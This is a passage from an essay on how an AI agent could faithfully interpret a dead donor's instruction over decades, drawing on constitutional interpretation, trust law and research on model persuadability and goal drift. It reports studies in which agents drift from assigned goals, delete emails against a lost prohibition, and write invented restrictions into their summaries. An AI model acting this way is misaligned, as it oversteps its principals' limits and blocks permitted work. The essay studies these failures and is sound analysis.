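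He thinks the same of Posner's imaginative reconstruction, and he gives an example that can be checked against a later law. A federal law gives longer sentences to some repeat offenders, but it ignores an earlier conviction if the offender has had his civil rights restored. Some minor offenders never lose their rights, so there is nothing to restore. One appeals court asked what a sensible Congress would have done and treated these offenders as if they had regained their rights. But when Congress later addressed the question directly, in a provision on domestic violence, it chose the opposite.

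Easterbrook accepts that a good secretary or sergeant sometimes departs from an order to achieve more of what the boss wants. But he says such examples assume "a single living principal, a single agent, a single maximand" (a maximand is whatever the agent should maximize). Ruth is a single principal, and she made no bargain with opponents to get her instruction passed, so his first two reasons have little force against an agent that reconstructs her intent. His third reason applies in full because she is dead. Easterbrook allows private agents discretion because it serves what the principal wants now, and because a principal can dismiss an agent who abuses it. Ruth has no present wants and can't dismiss anyone. The third reason may apply even more strongly to her agent than to judges, since Congress was at least there to prove Brennan wrong.

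### Heat cameras, trackers and guns

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects Americans against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at home and pointed a thermal imager at his house from the street. Parts of the house were unusually hot, which suggested growing lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held five to four that the agents had carried out a search, although nobody had gone inside. Justice Antonin Scalia, the Court's leading originalist, reasoned that the government was using new technology to learn what it could once have learned only by entering. He meant his rule to preserve the degree of privacy that people had in 1791.

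Scalia limited the rule to devices not in general public use. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the threat to privacy grows as devices become common, so the protection would disappear when people needed it most. An agent that followed Scalia's method for Ruth would work out what her lessons secured for a blind child in 2030 and try to secure as much for one in 2060. It would first have to decide whether the lessons secured a knowledge of braille or the ability to read.

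In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days without a valid warrant. All nine justices considered this a search, but for different reasons. Scalia, writing for five of them, held that the government had physically intruded on a man's property to get information, which would have counted as a search in 1791. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, thought it odd to decide a case about satellite tracking by the old law of trespass. The nearest eighteenth-century equivalent he could think of was a constable hiding in a coach to see where its owner went, which would have taken "a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". He preferred to ask whether the tracking went beyond what people reasonably expect, and concluded that four weeks of it did.

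Scalia replied that the hidden constable would have been making an unlawful search, and that the Court needed only the original meaning of "search", whether or not anything similar had happened at the time. But his rule depended on the police touching the car. As Alito pointed out, it would not help a driver whom they tracked through a device the manufacturer had installed. Alito admitted that judges applying his own test may mistake their expectations for those of a reasonable person. New technology can also change the expectations his test relies on.

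Gun cases show how hard it can be to decide what counts as an old equivalent. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that required people to prove a special need for self-protection before carrying a concealed gun. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government must show that a modern gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns, using old laws that are comparable but need not be identical. A federal appeals court then struck down a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders, because it found no old law close enough.

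The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), with Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, dissenting. Chief Justice Roberts relied on old laws that made people suspected of future violence post a bond, and on others that punished going armed to terrify the public. He drew from them the principle that the government may disarm someone who clearly threatens others with violence. He wrote that lower courts had wrongly treated the law as "trapped in amber". Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the test depends on how broadly judges state the principle behind the old laws. She wrote that judges who demand a close match assume early legislators used all the power they had, so legislators now can't regulate anything their predecessors left alone, but that judges who state the principle too broadly water down the right.

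In two rulings in June 2026, the Court applied the historical approach without settling how close a match must be. In one, the government defended a federal ban on guns for users of illegal drugs by comparing it to founding-era laws against "habitual drunkards". According to AmmoLand (2026), a news site for gun owners, the Court unanimously rejected the comparison because the old laws dealt with people who were drunk or dangerous at the time. It struck down the ban only as applied to Hemani, the marijuana user in the case.

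A week later, in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Hawaii law that barred people with gun permits from carrying handguns into shops and other private property open to the public without the owner's consent. Lucas (2026), in *SCOTUS Shoots Down Requiring Permission to Carry Handgun in Public Accommodations*, reports that Alito rejected the state's appeal to local values on the ground that the Second Amendment means the same everywhere in the country. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accused the majority of "protecting guns, not consistently preserving any principle of law", according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Wolford v. Lopez*.

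Ruth's past gifts raise the same difficulty as the old gun laws. Suppose again that she bought recorded books for the girl with weak hands. If the agent demands a close match, this gift has no bearing on the two children of 2060, whose hands are fine. If it infers the principle that Ruth paid for whatever a child needed, the gift would justify almost anything. Barrett's warning about silence also applies here. Ruth never gave money abroad, but that doesn't show she considered and rejected the idea.

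### Whether the living must obey the dead

Barrett also gave the usual democratic argument for originalism in *Rahimi*. Ratification was a democratic act that made the text fundamental law. Judges who later change its meaning change a law the people made, and nobody elected them to do that. In *An actual alternative to originalism* (2026), the election-law scholar Edward Foley (not the judge in the Pulitzer case) agrees that the text is binding, but he argues that a constitution is law only because people go on accepting it as law, so judges should read its words as people understand them today. Otherwise ancestors rule the living, and in America those ancestors denied women the vote and kept black people enslaved.

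Ruth could direct the money because it was hers, not because of a vote, and this is a simpler reason for her agent to care what she meant in 2030. Foley's argument carries over even less well. Ruth's trust does bind people in 2060 only because they still accept the law of trusts, but that law is largely a practice of carrying out donors' wishes, so accepting it gives no reason to read a donor's words in a sense she never knew. Unlike a constitution, which nobody can decline, Ruth's instruction doesn't govern anyone, and the children may decline their lessons.

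Living constitutionalists also argue that judges must adapt the US Constitution because voters can hardly ever change it. An amendment normally needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Originalists answer that the framers made amendment difficult on purpose, and that people will stop trying to amend the text if judges change it for them.

This argument is strong only when no court supervises the agent and the principal gave nobody else the power to amend. It seems even stronger for Ruth because she can no longer amend her instructions, but a court can change them through cy-près or deviation. An agent that can ask for such a ruling has little excuse for making the same change quietly and calling it interpretation.

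Thomas Jefferson attacked the authority of the dead more directly. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use and enjoy it but cannot restrict how the next one uses it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in about nineteen years. By then most of the people who had agreed to a law would be dead, so he concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after nineteen years. The same calculation would probably give more than thirty years today, because people live longer.

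Madison replied in February 1790 that laws with an expiry date would unsettle property and set off violent struggles as the date approached. He also thought the living could owe something to the dead. If one generation borrows money to fight off an invasion, the next benefits and can fairly help to repay it. He added that people who live under a law without repealing it can count as consenting to it. Without this tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would need everyone's agreement again whenever somebody came of age.

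This exchange applies to Ruth more directly than the argument about democracy, because Jefferson started from private property. He held that a dead man has no natural right to decide who gets his land, and that it passes to his heirs or creditors only because society has made a law for it. On this view, lawmakers in 2060 would not wrong Ruth if they redirected her fund. But Jefferson's argument is about what lawmakers may do, so it doesn't settle how an agent should read an instruction that the law still enforces.

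Madison's reply applies even better to a gift than to a constitution, because the town receives money for its children that it would not otherwise have, and donors would give less if they expected their terms to lapse after nineteen years. Jefferson's complaint is strongest against the idle $380,000, which nobody living can use. Ruth could have addressed that complaint with a clause allowing her terms to be revised after a fixed number of years.

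### Whether a method restrains the reader

Many originalists have argued that holding a constitution's meaning fixed keeps judges from imposing their own values. The constitutional scholar Michael Dorf thinks it more often disguises those values. In *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (Dorf on Law, 2026), he quotes Brennan's description of originalism as "arrogance cloaked as humility". He also mentions a dispute over whether a gun law from Louisiana's Black Code, a set of laws that oppressed freed slaves, could count as part of the nation's tradition. Counting it lets an unjust law justify modern ones, but judges who exclude it are choosing which history matters.

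Ruth's agent needs restraint as much as a justice does. A justice has eight colleagues who can expose a bad argument in a published dissent, while the agent may have nobody to check its reasoning. Researchers can test whether naming an interpretive method restrains an AI model, at least in constitutional cases.

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two questions as Supreme Court justices. The first was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional. The second was whether to overrule a precedent that let universities consider race in admissions. They asked each question first without naming a method and then with three different instructions. The two models agreed with each other every time.

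| Method named in the prompt | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Overrule the precedent on admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, named briefly | No | Yes |
| Originalism, with a long description | Yes | Yes |

(The last answer on admissions comes from their printed results, but their discussion gives it as "no".)

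Both originalist prompts named the same theory. The long one added that a meaning is settled only if at least 75 per cent of the original public would have recognised it, and that otherwise a judge may consider precedent, moral reasoning and other matters. This addition reversed the answer on abortion. The short prompt led both models to reject affirmative action, although most scholars think it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Coan and Surden suggest that the models may have associated originalism with conservative politics. If Ruth merely told her agent to respect her "original intent", it might likewise adopt the opinions of people who often use that phrase. She would do better to describe the method in her own words and try it on some invented cases first.

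Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to reconsider, and both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. They describe the exercise as an illustration rather than a robust experiment. They conclude that value judgments removed from one stage of a decision reappear at another, such as the wording of the prompt, and call this a "law of conservation of judgment".

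Later models hold to their answers better, though not all of them do. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges. Each model decided a case from the facts alone and later received an argument for the other side. When also shown its first answer, GPT-5.1 changed its decision 6 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on its reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 to 11 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 55 to 66 per cent of the time. When it was not shown its first answer, the same arguments led it to the opposite decision only 11 to 18 per cent of the time, so it seems to have responded more to being contradicted than to the arguments themselves. Most of the smaller models changed their decisions more than half the time.

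Even when two opposing advocates argued each case, so that a model had no single view to defer to, reversing their order changed the result in 11 to 18 per cent of trials for the same three families of large models. If Ruth's niece argues for hiring reading teachers, the agent should therefore have someone argue the other side, consider the two arguments in both orders, and treat the question as unsettled if its answer depends on the order.

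*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a particular judge's philosophy, using 110 Supreme Court cases and ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. When given no philosophy, the models matched the Court's decision 91 per cent of the time, mostly because they remembered it. The researchers then gave them an unnamed justice's leanings on fourteen questions, including originalism against living constitutionalism, and asked how that justice would decide. Each case appeared twice, once for a justice in the majority and once for a dissenter, so a model that ignored the description would be right half the time.

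With the description, the models were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best reached 71 per cent. They were right about justices in the majority 83 per cent of the time, but about dissenters only 41 per cent of the time. A description of someone's approach influences these models, but often not enough to outweigh what they already know. Ruth's agent would have no past ruling on her fund to remember, but it would know how courts have usually treated similar funds, and it might favour the usual result even where her letters supported a different one.

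### Constitutions for AI models

AI companies that write governing documents for their models have to decide how the models should read them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains a few firm prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone who seeks weapons capable of mass casualties, but most of it explains aims and reasons. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging from the words, the company's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions. This approach is mainly reconstructed intent, but it partly resembles Dworkin's search for the principles that best justify a whole body of law.

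OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The update based its guidance on faithfulness to human intent and dropped many detailed style rules, because OpenAI expects stronger models to use judgment where no instruction applies. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot similarly treated Alice's formula as evidence of a goal she had stated imperfectly.

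Dorf suggests that Supreme Court justices would do well to follow the approach Anthropic wants its models to take, which is to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" so that they can cope with new situations. He put the comparison to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which largely agreed, and he found its answers "a bit sycophantic". But Claude also pointed out where the comparison fails. Originalists want to stop unelected judges from overriding the public, a worry that doesn't apply neatly to a chatbot. And Anthropic can update Claude's constitution itself, without the democratic process that an amendment to the US Constitution requires.

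Broad principles are much less risky for Anthropic because it can rewrite any passage Claude misreads and train the next model on the new version. Ruth could have given her agent similar freedom in 2029, when she could still read its accounts and correct it. To give it that freedom after her death, she would need to name somebody who could amend her instruction, or limit the broad wording to decisions that others could easily reverse. A document like Anthropic's or OpenAI's would also guide how her agent read her words, and the agent's maker could revise that document in 2045 without consulting anyone who had known her.

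## How readings drift and harden over decades

Ruth's agent might read her instruction correctly in 2031 and misapply it in 2060 without deciding to change its reading. At each yearly review, it can move a little further from what she wrote, or keep an answer that no longer makes sense. But a faithful agent should make some changes, so it needs a way to tell which ones are right.

Suppose that in 2038 the agent replaces the children's paper primers with electronic displays, which raise and lower small pins to form braille letters. This is a legitimate update, because the children still learn braille and the agent can justify the purchase from Ruth's sentence alone.

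Suppose that in 2035 the agent buys large-print books for two pupils who have a little sight, to go with their braille lessons. In 2041 it buys them for a child who isn't learning braille, because the fund already pays for large print. By 2050 it is buying tablets for any pupil with weak eyes, and by 2060 it is paying for the school's computer classes. Each step looks much like the last, and nobody ever proposes spending a braille fund on computer classes. This is *drift*, in which an interpretation gradually moves away from its source without anyone deciding to change it.

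*Hardening* happens when an agent treats a past interpretation as binding in itself, even where it no longer serves its original purpose. In 2031 the agent limits spending to $10,000 a child so that the income will cover forty children. In 2060 one of the two remaining children needs a specialist teacher who costs $15,000. The agent refuses to pay because of the limit, although $380,000 is unspent.

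To tell these cases apart, the agent can ask what it would decide if it had Ruth's papers and the current facts but no record of its earlier decisions. It would still buy the displays, but it would not pay for the computer classes or turn down the specialist.

### How small errors add up

Drift usually starts when an agent bases each decision on the last one instead of rereading the person's instructions. Last year's report already contains an answer, so the agent checks only whether this year's case resembles last year's.

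Suppose one number measures how far a reading is from the correct one. Each yearly review starts from the previous reading and adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 (roughly, the typical size of an error). The variances add, so the total error after n reviews has a standard deviation of √n, which is about 5.5 after 30 reviews. If the agent instead reads Ruth's papers afresh each year, its typical error in 2060 is still about 1.

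Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that lean in one direction accumulate. The company that runs the agent may earn fees on unspent money, and people in town may lobby for their own projects, while nobody lobbies for Ruth. If each reading also leans 0.2 towards what suits the company, the lean alone adds up to 6 over thirty reviews. The table compares this with a fresh reading, and with an agent that moves last year's reading a tenth of the way back towards the source before starting from it.

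| Where each yearly reading starts | Random error after 30 reviews | Total lean after 30 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's reading | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Last year's reading, moved a tenth of the way back | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Ruth's papers | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Even a weak pull towards the source prevents most of the drift, because it keeps old errors from surviving at full strength.

An agent can also go wrong suddenly. If it has a 2 per cent chance each year of misreading Ruth's instructions badly enough to send the money to the wrong place, its chance of avoiding such a mistake for thirty years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. An agent that builds on its last reading will keep repeating the mistake, so on average it misreads her instructions for 7.7 of the thirty years. An agent that starts afresh each year does so for an average of only 0.6 years.

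Rereading doesn't correct an error the agent makes every time. If it misses the irony in one of Ruth's letters, it will probably miss it again next year. A fresh reading can also give old words newer meanings. If people in 2060 say they have "read" a book when they listened to it, the agent could apply that meaning and conclude that the two children already read perfectly well.

An agent can also lean in one direction without earning a fee for it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents were much more likely to break their instructions in one direction than in the other. Values learned in training, outside pressure and the history of the task so far all contributed.

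Some errors stay hidden for years. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes small, uncoordinated additions to standard contracts that make no difference until a borrower stops paying and someone exploits the new wording. Similarly, Ruth's agent might write "children with poor sight" instead of "blind children" in its report for 2040. The change makes no difference while every pupil is blind, but twenty years later someone might use those words to decide who gets the money.

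### From steamboats to home-grown wheat

The reading of American law on interstate trade has moved over decades, and it is hard to say whether it has drifted. The Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce "among the several States". In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), a dispute over New York's steamboat monopoly, the Supreme Court held that commerce included navigation. The Court left each state in charge of trade that stayed entirely within its borders and did not affect other states.

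The Court then read the power narrowly for a time. In 1895 it refused to let the government use antitrust law to break up a company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining, reasoning that manufacturing comes before commerce and isn't part of it. In 1918 it struck down a federal ban on shipping goods from factories that used child labour.

In 1937 the Court changed direction and let Congress protect unions at a steel company, because a strike there would disrupt trade between states. It went much further in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown more wheat than a federal quota allowed and meant to use much of it on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and the national price would fall. Congress could therefore limit even wheat that never left the farm.

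By then judges were asking whether an activity substantially affected interstate commerce, a test that came from earlier decisions and does not appear in the Constitution. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the government defended a ban on guns near schools by arguing that violent crime harms education, which in turn harms the economy. The Court rejected this argument five to four. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Court's case law had "drifted far from the original understanding" of the clause. But ten years later the Court relied on Filburn's case to let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

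Thomas's description is only partly right. In 1787 one farmer's wheat hardly affected prices in other states, but by 1942 there was a national market, and millions of farmers together could move its prices. A judge with only the constitutional text and the facts of 1942 might well have let Congress regulate that market. The same judge seems less likely to have allowed the gun law. Originalists and living constitutionalists also disagree about how much the later decisions should count.

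The Court could change course because people on both sides kept bringing cases, whereas an agent that judges alone may never hear an objection.

### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have watched AI agents drift over much shorter periods. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage shares for a fictional company. Each agent's goal was either to make profits or to reduce the carbon emissions of the firms it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

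Arike and colleagues measured drift by how much pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. An agent whose share fell from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. Telling agents that their assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift in every case.

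In another version, the agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Overall, the agents were worse at selling shares they held than at choosing new ones.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with a single repeated symbol, which produced little drift. When they restored the period but turned the agent's own replies into nonsense, drift increased. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and Ruth's agent would have thirty years of its own decisions to copy, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive.

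Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly drifted over 30 rounds. But when each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted for 30 rounds, several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

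In one version, most of the models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A new model that took over Ruth's fund in 2050 might likewise direct every new grant to braille but still renew the payment for computer classes each year.

### Messages passed along a chain

An agent that works for decades will also have to summarise its records, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what information survives when models repeatedly pass it on. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word news article containing 26 details and asked it to share the important parts with another AI agent. A fresh copy received that message and did the same, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains.

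On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the messages stayed about the same. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

This doesn't match the simple arithmetic above, in which errors keep growing. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They had models rewrite texts 50 times and found that different starting texts often moved towards similar results, which they call *attractors*. The pull was stronger when the instructions left the models more freedom. Ruth's agent might therefore stop drifting, but only once it had replaced her wishes with those of a typical donor. Her belief that a child should feel the words for herself might be lost in the process.

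Strict instructions help limit the distortion that builds up when a model repeatedly rewrites a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through French did little damage, but translating through Thai did a lot. In one news story, a lorry driver paid a fine after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story said that a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced such distortion.

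Prohibitions are especially easy to lose. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. Whenever an agent's working text grew too long, the agent replaced it with a summary. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6 per cent of users' instructions about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that agents keep what they need to continue a task, but not what they need to do it correctly.

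A lost prohibition can do harm. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which an agent managing a mailbox was forbidden to delete emails without the user's approval, which the user never gave. It deleted nothing before its first summary, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 runs. Restoring the rule to the summary reduced this to 13. If Ruth had forbidden her nephew to choose the teachers, her agent should keep that sentence where no summary could replace it.

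The most useful experiment for Ruth separates two possible causes of loss, keeping summaries short and writing each one from the last. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules. In some runs, one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In others, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough room for all of a game's rules. After eight rounds, the chains that used notes typically did only about as well as a single agent did after four.

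Liu then varied what the agents could see. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, on a scale of 0 to 5, in the later rounds of the ten games where using notes lowered its scores most.

| What each new agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
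| A single agent with its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70 per cent of the loss. Over all 56 games, the loss was smaller and the same change recovered about 60 per cent of it. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little. The writers carried most of the facts in each note into the next but rarely added new ones. Liu thinks this is because an agent can see some rules only when it compares several rounds, and by then the earlier observations are gone.

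Ruth's agent could lose evidence in the same way. In 2035 it might omit the recorded books she bought in 2027 from its summary, because every child was learning braille and the gift seemed irrelevant. By 2060 that gift would be some of the best evidence of whether she valued braille itself or reading. Her papers are short compared with thirty years of accounts, so the agent could easily keep them all and reread them at every review.

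### When a past reading becomes the rule

Readings often begin to harden when people sensibly decide to treat similar cases alike. Courts do this by following precedent. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it could not overrule its own decisions. It kept to this rule until 1966, when it announced that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development.

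People can also keep repeating a formula after forgetting the reason for it. Government bonds often contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "with equal step"), which promises that the bonds will rank equally with the government's other debts. Ranking decides who gets paid first when a company goes bankrupt, but nobody can liquidate a country, so it is unclear what the promise adds. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, report that lawyers often explain terms they don't understand with stories about how the terms began.

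The clause seemed harmless until 2000. According to Euromoney's *Pari passu clause is a threat to the markets*, the investment firm Elliott Associates had won a judgment against Peru in New York but could find few assets there to seize. Elliott argued that debts that ranked equally had to be paid equally, so Peru could not pay its other bondholders and leave Elliott unpaid. A court in Brussels accepted the argument, and Peru settled. From 2011, courts in New York adopted a similar reading against Argentina.

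Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful changes to the clause did not begin until late 2014, although the rulings put a multitrillion-dollar market at risk. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the old wording. If well-paid lawyers with so much at stake took three years to revise a sentence, an agent may easily keep an obsolete spending limit that leaves one child without a teacher. It might even invent a reason for the limit, as the lawyers did for their clause.

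Islamic law offers an older example involving gifts like Ruth's. The founder of a *waqf*, a permanent endowment, sets its terms. Under a traditional maxim, the founder's stipulation is like the text of the Lawgiver, meaning God. A strict reading of the maxim makes a dead donor's instructions nearly as binding as scripture. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya argued that the comparison applied only to interpretation, so people should read the founder's words as carefully as scripture but did not have to obey every term.

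Jurists also made exceptions. In the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, a judge could approve a longer lease than the founder allowed if nobody would rent the property on the founder's terms. He could also sometimes exchange a property even if the founder had forbidden it. Even so, the economist Timur Kuran argues that the system's rigidity tied up resources in outdated uses for centuries. The rigidity also protected endowments, because a ruler who wanted to seize one had to attack something that people regarded as sacred.

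### How a guess turns into a rule

AI agents may harden their readings without any such tradition, because a model rewriting a tentative statement can drop the "perhaps". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models reword sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as to make it less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. Rewriting could turn "Ruth may have named the town because she knew its children" into "Ruth named the town because she knew its children", and the agent would lose its reason to keep looking for evidence.

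An agent that receives a summary often can't tell which statements rest on evidence and which are guesses. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced the causes of 35 failed runs by agents that had summarised their work. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for summaries that contained invented rules. In one case an agent tried to publish release notes to the wrong place, and the system rejected the request. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the notes needed approval, although it did not. In the main follow-up tests, 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of another's contained an unsupported restriction. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

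These rates are low, but Ruth's agent might summarise its work every month for thirty years. At 2.4 per cent, about nine of its 360 summaries would contain an invented restriction. It is less clear whether later agents would obey them. In Chu's planned test, replacing the invented restrictions with neutral text made no significant difference to how often the next agent asked for confirmation. False permissions seemed to matter more. In a later analysis, removing them cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

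Chu also prevented many of the invented restrictions by replacing a vague sentence in the original instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining where such requirements come from. In new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and the agents still asked for approval where they needed it. Ruth could similarly list her limits and state that the agent must not add others.

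### What stability is worth

An agent still shouldn't reconsider everything each year. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important for a rule to be settled than to be correct. A braille teacher can't plan a career around a fund that might drop her next year, and a child who is halfway through learning braille needs to finish. Predictability also makes favouritism easier to detect, because people can notice when the agent departs from its usual practice.

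When the evidence is close, an agent that reads the instructions afresh each time may change its answer often. Suppose it reads Ruth's papers every year, independently of its earlier readings, and each time has a 70 per cent chance of choosing braille teaching and a 30 per cent chance of choosing talking devices. The chance that its answer changes from one year to the next is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. Over thirty years it would switch about twelve times, and it might achieve less than an agent that kept to either option.

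The agent can avoid most of this by keeping its current practice unless a fresh reading shows it is clearly wrong. Past decisions then count because people rely on them, not because they prove what Ruth meant. After such a review, the agent would drop the $10,000 spending limit, since nobody benefits from it any longer.

### A judge kept in storage

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a more ambitious way to prevent drift. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would let an institution pursue the same goal for millions of years. Its founders would store the goal as a mind rather than in writing. This mind could be a detailed copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. It resembles Schafer's trained representative,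 except that the institution would keep it unchanged and run it only when needed.

Storing the mind accurately is the easy part. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage to a given piece of data. If the institution uses the version found in most copies, the chance of an error is about 1 in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different places also prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

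When a hard case arises, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the judge, explains the situation and asks for a decision. The copy hasn't decided any earlier cases, so it hasn't learned bad habits from them. Other AI systems do the daily work, trying to do what the judge would want and asking when they aren't sure. Ruth's agent could use such a judge to avoid building each year's reading on the last.

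But a judge can change while it learns about the case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest three signs that a judge has drifted:

- What it now wants plainly contradicts values that the original judge had stated clearly.
- A copy that knows less hears a short, accurate summary of the decision and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The decision depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments, or on something else that the judges themselves consider irrelevant.

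The institution can test for each sign. It can have less informed copies of the agent supervise the more informed ones, or explain the same case to many copies in different ways and let them compare their conclusions.

These tests would catch some of the drift in the braille fund. If the stored judge had stated in 2030 that the money was for blind children, a decision to pay for everyone's computer classes would contradict that statement. The judge would also have no record of the large-print books and tablets that made the classes look like a small step.

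### Teaching the judge about 2060

The judge has been stored since 2030, so it must first learn what has changed. The agent whose reading may already have drifted will probably choose which facts to tell it. If the agent has come to think of the fund as a general school fund, it might describe the dyslexic children at length and never mention blind children in other countries. Copies of the judge can help decide what the other copies should be told, but they can't ask about an invention they have never heard of.

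The order in which the agent learns facts may also matter. Suppose one copy first hears that both children are happy with spoken text, and then that $380,000 is idle. It might conclude that braille is obsolete and look for another use for the money. A second copy first hears about blind children abroad who have no teachers, and might fund braille lessons there before considering whether spoken text would serve them better. If both copies eventually learn the same facts and still disagree, it isn't obvious which one is following the instructions faithfully.

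Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the agent would have to test a sample. If twenty copies with different briefings split eleven to nine, the agent has learned that the evidence doesn't settle the question. If all twenty agree, the order probably made little difference, but they may all have missed the same fact.

It can also be hard to tell drift from learning. Suppose the 2030 judge shares Ruth's distrust of talking machines. One copy spends a week with the machines of 2060, finds they work well and approves them. A second copy, which has heard only a summary, objects that Ruth never wanted a machine to read for the children. The first copy may have abandoned her values, or the second may still be imagining the faulty machines of 2029. Giving the second copy the same experience might settle the matter, but the second copy would then no longer be an independent check.

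If the stored mind were a copy of Ruth's own brain, it would be much closer to her than any prediction, and questioning it might be the nearest thing to asking the briefed Ruth. But waking such a person, asking her one question and then resetting her could wrong her terribly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that resetting human minds like this would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too.

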